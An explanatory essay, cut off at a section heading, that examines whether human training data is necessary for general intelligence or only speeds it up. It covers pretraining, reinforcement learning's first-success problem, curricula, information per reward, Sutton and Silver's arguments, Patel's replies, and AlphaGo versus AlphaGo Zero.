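# Is Human Training Data Necessary for General Intelligence, or Only an Accelerant?

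## What the claim says and the background it needs

Human training data is the record of what people have written, said and done that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It can be text, computer code, images, video or game moves. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learn first from a vast amount of it. Researchers disagree about whether this is necessary. Some think human text is the source of most of these systems' intelligence. Others think it is an accelerant that saved time, and that a machine that learned only from the consequences of its own actions could also reach general intelligence, but more slowly and as a more alien kind of mind. The best-known critics of reliance on human data are Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs.

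### How a language model is made

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. It starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are initially random. Developers feed the network text cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and at each point it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the text is "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea", and the network has reached "a pot of". If it gives "tea" a probability of 0.25, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be about 0.69. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the error. Over trillions of such predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict what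 people wrote.

The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, stresses that a base model has learned only to predict the next token, not to answer questions. If given a question, it may well continue with three more, as if the text were a page of homework.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the top bracket on the form. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need over 50,000 years to finish it. The sources include crawled web pages, software code, licensed datasets, printed texts the company acquired, and chats from users who gave permission.

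Developers next fine-tune the base model by training it to imitate good responses to instructions, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers instructions. Many then train it further on people's preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which people rank the model's answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings from thousands of comparisons, and training adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

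That last step is already a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to increase a reward. In another form, a program scores the outcome without any human judgement. For example, a model might write out eight attempts at 17 × 24. If three end in 408, the correct answer, they get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. Training then makes the steps in the three successful attempts slightly more probable and the steps in the others slightly less. Nobody has given the model a worked solution, so it may settle on a method that no person showed it. But it has to reach 408 at least once to get any reward, and a network with random weights would almost never do so, because it emits random tokens. Much of the dispute about human data concerns how a learner gets those first successes.

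Pretraining has usually been the largest stage, but that may have changed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, a claim he based on talk on Twitter. He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing power it uses.

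### Four claims in one

People who call human data an accelerant tend to assert four things together:

1. Human data speeds progress. With it, a system reaches a given level of ability using less computing power, experience or time.
2. Human data is not necessary. A system could reach general intelligence without it.
3. Human data may cap ability. A system that learns from people may stop near the limits of what people know.
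4. Leaving human data out yields a more alien mind, one that people find harder to predict or understand.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue mainly for the cap. They write that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot by itself take a system beyond human ability in important fields, because existing records do not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet. They see a further cap in how developers assign rewards. If an expert judges each proposed action before anyone has tried it, the system cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They discuss alienness only briefly, granting that moving away from human data may make future systems harder to interpret.

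The mild version of the cap is that pure imitation eventually reaches a limit. The strong version is that starting from human data holds a system back even after long reinforcement learning. An example from the same essay supports only the mild version. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Starting from human proofs left it plenty of room to improve, though its result was still within human reach, since the contest is for school pupils.

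Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviewed Sutton, accepts some of these claims and rejects others in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He thinks AI systems will probably one day find a general method that starts from nothing and outperforms everything trained before it, so he grants that human data is dispensable in the end. But he denies that it does harm, pointing out that AlphaGo learned from human games of Go and was still superhuman, even if AlphaZero, which used none, was better. A researcher could consistently take the opposite view on both points, holding that a system must begin with human text to make any progress and must then leave it behind to progress further.

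"Alien" is also ambiguous, because a system can differ from people in its concepts, conventions, failures or goals without differing in the others. A theorem prover might invent a notation that no mathematician can read and still pursue the goal its developers set. A chatbot might pursue a goal that no person would have, even though it writes faultless English.

### Three senses of "necessary"

For a given level of ability, let C<sub>H</sub> be the least computing power needed to reach it with human data, and C<sub>0</sub> the least needed without. Human data is an accelerant if C<sub>0</sub> is larger than C<sub>H</sub> but finite. It is necessary in principle if C<sub>0</sub> is infinite, meaning no amount of computing or time would be enough. It is necessary in practice if C<sub>0</sub> is finite but more than anyone can obtain in the period under discussion.

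Different evidence bears on necessity in principle and necessity in practice. A single general intelligence that arose without human records would refute necessity in principle, but a failed attempt to build one cannot establish it, since the attempt may just have been too small. Claims of necessity in practice need to specify a date, because budgets grow and algorithms improve, so a claim that is true in 2026 may be false in 2040.

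The remaining sense of "necessary" concerns the first general system. If human data makes such a system cheaper to build, and rival laboratories have similar budgets, somebody will build one with human data before anybody builds one without it, even if the other route would take only a year longer. Whether human data is then necessary depends on whether the slower route could have succeeded alone. Patel thinks it could not have come first. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, and argues that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He also expects that if language models reach general intelligence first, the successors they build will follow Sutton's vision. Such a successor might learn nothing from human records but exist only because an earlier system had learned from them.

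### What counts as general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skill, and proposes to measure it with the kinds of test psychologists use on people. This is a reasonable working definition, but taken literally it makes human data necessary simply because the tests cover things like language and history, which no system could know without contact with human records. The more interesting possibility is a system that learns to reason and learn at an adult's level without human data, then picks up the language and the facts much as an immigrant would. The definition therefore needs a proviso. A system has general intelligence if it can match a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks once it has had a fair chance to learn the language and facts those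 tasks presuppose.

OpenAI's definition favours human data more heavily. Its charter, quoted in Franzen (2026), *Welcome to the AGI era*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and most such work relies on human language, law and software. In September 2026 the company said that its model GPT-6 Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. If so, the first general system used human data, but that doesn't show that human data was necessary. The AGI claim is also disputed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported objections from Australian specialists. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when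 journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a contrasting measure in 2019. As *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes it, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, allowing for what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard the generalization was. His reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes it, is that enough training data can produce skill on a benchmark without any general reasoning ability. On this measure, training on ten trillion tokens lowers a system's score for a given level of skill. A system that knew no human language but mastered each unfamiliar game in an hour could score higher than a model that had read everything.

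The answer may also depend on the kind of intelligence. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) suggests that language may be more important for human intelligence than many cognitive scientists have assumed, while input without language should be enough for the kinds found in other animals.

### Human data and human design

A system that uses no human data still depends on people. For example, a program can start from random weights and learn chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. But people chose the game, wrote its rules into the simulator, designed the network and decided to reward checkmate. These choices are human design, which determines what the system can encounter and what counts as success. Human data, by contrast, gives a system behaviour to copy or human judgments to satisfy.

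Silver and Sutton's own programme relies heavily on human design. They want to replace experts' verdicts with "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment, such as a user's resting heart rate or the tensile strength of a new material, but somebody still has to choose the signal. One of their examples, exam results as a reward for a system that teaches languages, comes close to using human data, because people wrote the exam. They acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. Patel, setting out Sutton's case, applies the point to current models, whose reinforcement learning happens in "human furnished playgrounds" that developers build to instil particular skills.

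How much this matters depends on how easily general intelligence arises. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* contrasts an "easy paths" hypothesis, that a learner would become generally intelligent in many environments, with a "hard paths" hypothesis, that in most environments it would develop only narrow skills. If the paths are easy, a rough simulator and a lot of computing power might be enough. If they are hard, designers would have to build in the right features, perhaps competing agents or realistic physics, and learning from scratch would depend on a lot of human knowledge about what produces general intelligence.

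Recordings also blur the border between human data and other data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates device-generated data, such as natural images, sounds and genome sequences, from human-generated data, such as text, speech, code and the labels on images. A photograph of a forest counts as device-generated, although a person aimed the camera. But a system can copy the behaviour in a video of someone making a bed, so for the question of necessity the video belongs with human data.

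### Human data at one remove

Human data also enters training indirectly, most commonly through synthetic text. A model that has learned from human writing produces new text, and developers train the next model on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models alongside public web data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how datasets for fine-tuning have changed. People wrote the instructions for the 61 tasks in Natural Instructions, which has 193,000 worked instances. A model generated the material for Unnatural Instructions, and training on this somewhat noisy set gave results comparable to training on high-quality human data. This is good evidence that developers can save human labour, but it is no evidence that they can do without human data, because the generating model had learned from people. Testing that would require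 data from a source that doesn't draw on human records, such as a set of random programs.

Human data can also enter a system through preferences. Anthropic employs crowd workers to choose between answers, and a reward model trained on such choices is then used to train a language model, without training it on the workers' own words. Human data can also enter through the starting weights. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model, the new experience may contain no human examples, but the model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text. The claim that a system learned something by reinforcement learning alone may therefore be true only of the final stage of its training.

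### The main positions

Silver and Sutton hold that human data gave AI its breadth and that experience must now become the main source of improvement. Silver is also a cofounder of Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton now goes further, and has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience rather than from people. The two call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Patel thinks AI will eventually be able to do without human data but probably needs it at the start. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the human brain as proof that a different paradigm can reach general intelligence, and predicts that this paradigm will need very little computing power for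 training. Others think culture matters most. On their view, a human brain is an enlarged primate brain, and what sets people apart is the knowledge that earlier generations left them, which would make human records the substance of general intelligence rather than just an aid to it. Whatever their researchers believe is possible in principle, OpenAI and Anthropic build their leading models by pretraining on human data and then adding reinforcement learning.

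## Arguments from learning theory

An untrained model can earn its first reward only by chance. The main technical argument for human data comes from calculating how likely that is.

### The cost of the first success

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a problem has one correct answer, 50 tokens long. The model receives a reward of 1 for producing that answer and 0 for anything else. With random weights, it picks each token almost uniformly at random, so the chance of success is about 1 in 50,000<sup>50</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>235</sup>. Ten billion computers, each making a billion billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, would have made fewer than 10<sup>46</sup> attempts.

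Now suppose that pretraining has given the model a 90% chance of choosing each token correctly when the tokens before it are correct. Its chance of getting all 50 tokens right is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 194. A few hundred attempts will probably include a success, and reinforcement learning can then make successes more frequent.

Real problems accept many wordings, so the example overstates the difficulty. But if 10<sup>100</sup> strings counted as correct, the random model would still succeed only once in 10<sup>135</sup> attempts. Even the 90% model would complete a 500-token answer only about once in 10<sup>23</sup> attempts, so developers preparing a model for long tasks often add a stage of "mid-training" on data that resembles the behaviour they want. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, explains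 that this stage raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Failed attempts at a text problem use up only computing power, but failures in the physical world can also waste time and money or destroy equipment. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a learning system control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. One bad error would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Another panellist, Kyle Cranmer, expected reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are fast and practically free, but pointed out that experiments on a real system take time and money even when they break nothing.

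None of this makes human data necessary in principle. A network's weights are a finite string of bits. If some setting of them would produce general intelligence, a program that tried settings at random and could recognise the right one would eventually find it. C<sub>0</sub>, the computing power needed without human data, would then be enormous but finite. The exploration argument is therefore about necessity in practice, and it assumes the learner has no better method than waiting for a complete answer.

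### Rewards for partial progress

Random search is faster if a checker can score an unfinished answer, for example by rewarding each correct token as soon as it appears. The search then needs about 50,000 tries to find the first token, keeps it, and needs about 50,000 more to find the second. A 50-token answer takes about 2.5 million tries, which a computer can make in moments. A curriculum, a series of tasks of rising difficulty, has the same effect. The trainer rewards the first token alone, then the first two together, and so on, so the learner has only one new token to find at each stage.

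Several formal results generalise this arithmetic. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of a task with many steps. When only the final outcome earns a reward, the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps. A curriculum that gradually lengthens the task makes the total number of attempts polynomial, provided that the gradient for each new step doesn't shrink too fast. In this analysis, the curriculum is equivalent to rewarding every step. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a similar improvement for a model that must find a path through a tree of reasoning steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, when only outcomes are rewarded, any method of improving a pretrained model by querying a reward can, in the worst case, need exponentially many queries to improve significantly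 on the base model. A reward model that can judge the partial answer after each token removes the exponential dependence on length.

So a learner without human data need not face the 10<sup>235</sup>, but it does need a source of partial rewards. A checker that can confirm each token of a particular answer already contains that answer, and if a person wrote it, the reward is itself human data. One of the two curricula in the tree-reasoning paper relies on existing answers in this way, because it starts the model partway along a correct solution and then gives shorter and shorter hints. The other only limits how many steps the model may take, which requires tasks that can be cut short but no worked solutions. The theorems assume that a task can be arranged in gradual steps like these, so the practical question is how many of the abilities that make up general intelligence can be arranged this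 way without copying the steps from people.

### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel disputes that imitation learning and reinforcement learning are different in kind. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he writes that imitation learning "is just short horizon RL" in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token a person wrote.

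The claim can be checked by comparing the two updates. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives to token a, and let a∗ be the token in the human text. Pretraining increases log π(a∗), so it moves the weights along the gradient

∇ log π(a∗).

In the reinforcement learning version, the model samples a token and earns 1 if it is a∗ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is the sum over all tokens of probability times reward, which is just π(a∗). Since the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, the gradient of the expected reward is

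∇ π(a∗) = π(a∗) ∇ log π(a∗).

The two updates point in the same direction, but the expected-reward update is π(a∗) times the size of the imitation update, where π(a∗) is the probability the model gives the right token, so it almost vanishes when that token is improbable. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Imitation raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 − π(a∗), and expected reward raises it in proportion to π(a∗)(1 − π(a∗)).

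| Probability of the right token | Push from imitation | Expected push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The methods are nearly interchangeable at the bottom of the table but differ by a factor of 50,000 at the top. If training changed only this one score, in small steps at a fixed learning rate, raising the probability of a correct guess from 1 in 50,000 to even odds would take about 12 units of training by imitation and about 50,000 by expected reward. Expected reward takes longer because only a correct guess produces the update that imitation produces every time, and the untrained model makes 49,999 wrong guesses for each correct one.

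*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that trained the same kind of image classifier in two ways on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One method gave the network the correct label, and the other rewarded it only when its sampled guess matched the label. The classifier improved steadily when trained on labels, but when trained on rewards it made no meaningful progress from a low starting success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image.

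The same paper also offers a partial fix. Standard reinforcement learning divides the sum of the successful updates by the number of attempts, N, whereas the new method divides it by the number of successes, K. This gives rare successes much more weight, and as N grows the result approaches the imitation gradient. With enough guesses per image, the method closely tracked training on labels. Part of the weakness of learning from reward therefore comes from the choice of formula. But the method does nothing when K is 0, and the researchers briefly pretrained their maze-solving network with supervision so that its success rate would not start at zero.

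Patel is right in a looser sense. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes imitation as a special case of policy gradient, the standard family of reinforcement learning methods, in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and all count as equally good. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that imitation is exactly equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the demonstrator, multiplied by 1/π. The multiplier cancels the shrinkage in the derivation above. Patel's reward "in proportion to how well" the model predicted also gives ordinary pretraining if the reward is log π(a∗) itself. All these versions need the human token at every position to compute the reward, so they explain why models learn so efficiently from human text but don't show how to replace it.

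The 1/π multiplier makes learning from nothing feasible, but Wu and colleagues also found that it can harm a model that already has some skill, because it makes training put too much weight on the demonstrator's oddest choices. They cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which turns the update into the expected-reward gradient for a one-token episode. On a small model already specialised in mathematics, they measured an average gain of 15.66 points across five mathematics benchmarks, against 2.09 for standard imitation.

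Imitation and true reinforcement learning differ even when their gradients agree. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that in imitation the context is always the demonstrator's own text. The model guesses token 31 after reading 30 tokens that a person wrote, and its guess doesn't affect what it reads next. In true reinforcement learning, it would have to continue from its own mistakes. A chain of one-token episodes therefore gives the model no practice in recovering from errors, except where people wrote their recoveries down.

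### Information in a token and in a reward

The same contrast holds when the information is measured in bits. An untrained model choosing among 50,000 tokens learns log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or about 15.6, bits from seeing the right one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this falls to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the context makes most tokens fairly predictable. A success-or-failure reward carries at most 1 bit, and only when the odds are even. At a success rate of 1 in 194, it carries less than 0.05 bits, spread over all 50 tokens of the attempt. Reasoning models now write far more than 50 tokens before they get a reward. The paper estimates that they receive less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for long chains of reasoning, and less than 1 bit per million for the hardest tasks that models could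 manage in 2025.

These figures are upper limits on what a learner could absorb, and a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment may be worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* emphasizes this. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model often brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be baffling if only the number of bits mattered. The post's explanation is that the reward's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern the wording of text. A few such bits are enough when the model is already close to the required behaviour, but both the post and the pessimists hold that they are far too few to teach it language from scratch.

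The Oxford piece hypothesizes that further reinforcement learning will bring fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did, because reinforcement learning has produced great depth in narrow areas, while predicting text gives practice in every subject people have written about. If so, human data would matter more for general intelligence than for any single skill.

These arguments compare human text with rewards, but a learner's experience contains much more than rewards. A single uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds about 1.6 million bits. Much of that is redundant, but a system that predicts what it will see after each action gets a detailed correction at every moment, with no person involved. Patel himself writes that animals learn far more from their surroundings than the reward at the end of an episode, and Sutton's proposed architecture includes a transition model for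 this kind of learning. The shortage of bits in rewards is therefore an argument against learning from reward alone. It does not show that experience contains too little information, though predicting camera images may teach a system little about contract law or algebra.

### When reward alone produces thinking

Some reasoning models learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning on final answers. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when to expect this. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour directly from rewards, without building a model of its environment to plan with.

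They define a thought as an action that earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal "thought state", on which its later behaviour depends. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so every thought reduces the value of the rewards that follow it. They prove that an optimal agent would never think, because it would already know what to do. Thinking can help only while the agent is still learning. Their main theorem is that a learner that improves its behaviour by exact calculation will adopt a thought only if its existing behaviour is worth more after the thought than without it. If each step of delay reduces value by 10%, the behaviour that the thought triggers must be more than 11% better.

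In their example, an agent is in a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end. It walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch states before walking. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking. If it had walked left in both states, switching would not have helped. Reward can therefore select for thinking only when the starting policy already contains a useful behavior to switch to.

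Hanna and Corrado then tested this in a grid of 25 squares. An agent had to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left, and was rewarded only for completing both. Some agents first learned by imitating a programmed player that wandered between the two corners and output "A" or "B" depending on its destination. These agents learned the combined task, and learned it much faster if they could output the letters. One of them would output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. Agents that started from random weights never learned the task, with or without the letters.

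The same paper also reports a test in which several open language models added five four-digit numbers. Writing correct partial sums into the prompt raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from about 5% to 96%, but left it only a single addition to do. The result confirms that a good thought helps, but not that the model would produce one on its own.

The result shows that the starting point matters. It is often taken to favour human data, but the demonstrations that provided the starting point in the grid came from a program. An agent might also acquire such building blocks from its own practice on easier tasks, which would again be a curriculum. Hanna and Corrado acknowledge that it is an open question where useful starting policies would come from in domains other than language.

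### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) bases his case against human data on seventy years of AI research, which he argues favours general methods that can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning. He says researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which "always helps in the short term". Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

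These examples give mixed evidence about whether human training data is necessary. Sutton was writing mainly about knowledge that researchers built in by hand, which is human design rather than training data. Statistical speech recognisers, which beat systems based on hand-written rules about the vocal tract, learned from recordings of people talking. Modern vision systems learned from large collections of images, usually labelled by people. The successful methods in both fields therefore used human data, and only the game-playing examples suggest that a system can do without it.

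Even chess is a mixed case. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who calls himself a non-expert outsider to the field, notes that Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second but also judged them by some 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. He guesses that a self-taught program like DeepMind's later AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. His main complaint is that Sutton says what works "ultimately" without giving a date. Sutton's claim could be true in the long run and still be poor advice for the next ten years, which is the difference between necessity in principle and necessity in practice.

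In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked Sutton whether language models fit the pattern. Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel then asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add experience. Sutton granted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that the cause is psychological, because researchers get locked into their approach.

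That is a claim about research communities. If it is right, a laboratory that depends on human text may neglect better methods, and the field may lose years. It gives no reason to think that a particular network learns worse from experience because it was first trained on books. The essay concedes that human knowledge speeds up early progress. Its argument that this knowledge is unnecessary is a reasonable induction from narrower problems, but it doesn't estimate when the crossover will come for general intelligence.

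### "Reward is Enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a more ambitious hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. For example, to reduce its hunger effectively, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals that might steal them. Pursuing one simple goal in a complicated world therefore requires perception, motor control, memory and social intelligence. The paper conjectures that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich enough environment, would acquire general intelligence.

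Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience the agent would need, and they add that one can construct environments in which learning will fail. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect C<sub>0</sub> to be finite but doesn't indicate its size. For example, an agent that must stumble on a 50-token answer to receive its only reward is also maximising reward, but it would not find the answer in any feasible amount of time.

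The hypothesis doesn't exclude learning from people either. The environment may contain humans, and the paper suggests that an agent rewarded for other things could learn to imitate them, much as a baby learns by watching its mother. The paper also allows for innate knowledge, which by definition an agent can't get from its own experience. This knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines.

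TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the broadest reading, since one can describe almost any competent behaviour after the fact as serving some reward. The conjecture about learning agents is more definite and could turn out false. But its supporting examples in 2021 were agents for board games, video games and robotic grasping, and the paper itself calls these settings far narrower than the environments animals face.

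### Whether human data sets a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* shifts the argument from what is possible to what limits current systems. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents, which learned by reinforcement in simulators, never progressed from closed problems with clear rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that human data made systems general. But they think this data is running out, because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. They also expect an improving agent to soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, whereas its own experience gets harder and richer as it improves.

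More fundamentally, they argue that human data contains human errors. An agent trained to reason on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing predictions against the world. A system that only imitates people would, they argue, repeat what people already believe. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect that a self-taught system could find more efficient ones.

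The mathematics of imitation partly supports this. Log-likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in human text, so a perfectly trained model would predict what people write as well as possible. Predicting text that well can require more than human ability. For example, if a web page gives a large number followed by its two prime factors, the writer may simply have multiplied the primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number to predict them. However, the objective does not favour a true theory that no one has written down over a popular false one.

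Once reinforcement learning begins, the objective changes and this limit no longer applies, but human data could still hold a system back in a subtler way. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model sometimes does, and a model trained on human text may almost never try a step that people would find absurd. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* gives this worry a formal basis, since its exponential training requirements arise for answers to which the base model gives almost no probability.

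Suppose one of the 50 tokens in the earlier example is so unfamiliar that the pretrained model gives it a probability of one in a billion, which is 20,000 times lower than its probability in a blind draw. The model still has a 90% chance at each of the others, so it finds the whole answer about once in 175 billion attempts, compared with once in 10<sup>235</sup> for the random model. At least 26 of the 50 tokens would have to be this unlikely before the random model had the better odds. Human data therefore remains an enormous advantage for discoveries that combine a few unfamiliar steps with many familiar ones. It would become a disadvantage only for ways of thinking that are almost entirely unfamiliar, or for a learner that had already advanced through a good series of intermediate steps of its own.

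### Patel's reply and the fossil-fuel comparison

In the interview, Sutton objected to the idea that a language model gives later learning a head start. He said that a "prior" must be knowledge about something, and that a language model has no goal, so nothing it says can count as right. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation and planning, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from that world.

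In his reply of October 2025, Patel thinks a language model obviously helps a system start learning from the truth, whether or not it "really" models the world. Developers used reinforcement learning to train models that reach Olympiad gold and write whole applications, and he says they could not have done so from scratch. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because it will eventually be served cold.

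On this narrower point the calculations support Patel. A model needs no goal during pretraining to improve its odds from 1 in 10<sup>235</sup> to 1 in 194 on a task that someone specifies afterwards. But his evidence comes from systems that started from human text, so it does not establish his claim that nobody could have started from scratch. That claim is probably true of a learner that gets one reward per answer, but it is less well supported for a learner with a well-designed curriculum and a rich stream of observations. The calculations also do not affect Sutton's point about the physical world, since pretraining on text may help much less there than in mathematics if the text lacks the relevant facts.

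Patel borrows the fossil-fuel comparison from Sutskever's talk at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him as saying that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the supply had peaked. Silver and Sutton would agree that the data is running out. Patel instead uses the comparison to argue that this finite supply is a necessary first stage.

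The comparison is weaker in one respect because data files, unlike oil, can be copied, a point that The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* touches on. Every new laboratory can train on the same internet, so at the peak, pretraining on human text stops improving but remains available. That makes human data even more attractive as a first stage than coal was. It also makes it harder to tell from AI companies' behaviour whether they could have managed without human data, because a company with free access to it has little reason to find out.

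## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Researchers who work on games have often tried to do without human data, unlike the companies that build language models. In Go, StarCraft II and Minecraft, they have trained systems both with and without it on the same or nearly the same task. These comparisons are closer to a controlled test than anything in other fields.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

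Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers trained early versions of AlphaGo to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs. The program then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned from those games to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using one network to find plausible moves and the other to judge the resulting positions. Like pretraining for a language model, the human games made AlphaGo's first attempts good enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

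AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, started from random weights and trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the neural network and search that it used instead. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined, which the network then evaluates. At every branch, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, and U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher p and smaller for moves the search has already tried many times.

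The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.05, but the positions after it turn out so well that 800 of the 1,600 simulations go that way. The search then assigns the move a probability π of 0.5. When the game ends, the winner supplies a result z, which is 1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

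plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict winners. The second is the same kind of loss that pretraining uses, with the search's probabilities in place of the human token. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learned largely by imitation, but it imitated its own search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to copy.

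Self-play also avoids the problem of the first success. When two random players play Go, one of them has to win, so even the first game produces a useful result. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner, which provides a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match 100 games to 0 against that version, which had trained for several months. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, two design changes each added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating. A player rated 200 Elo points above another wins about 75% of their games.

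### Imitating people compared with self-play

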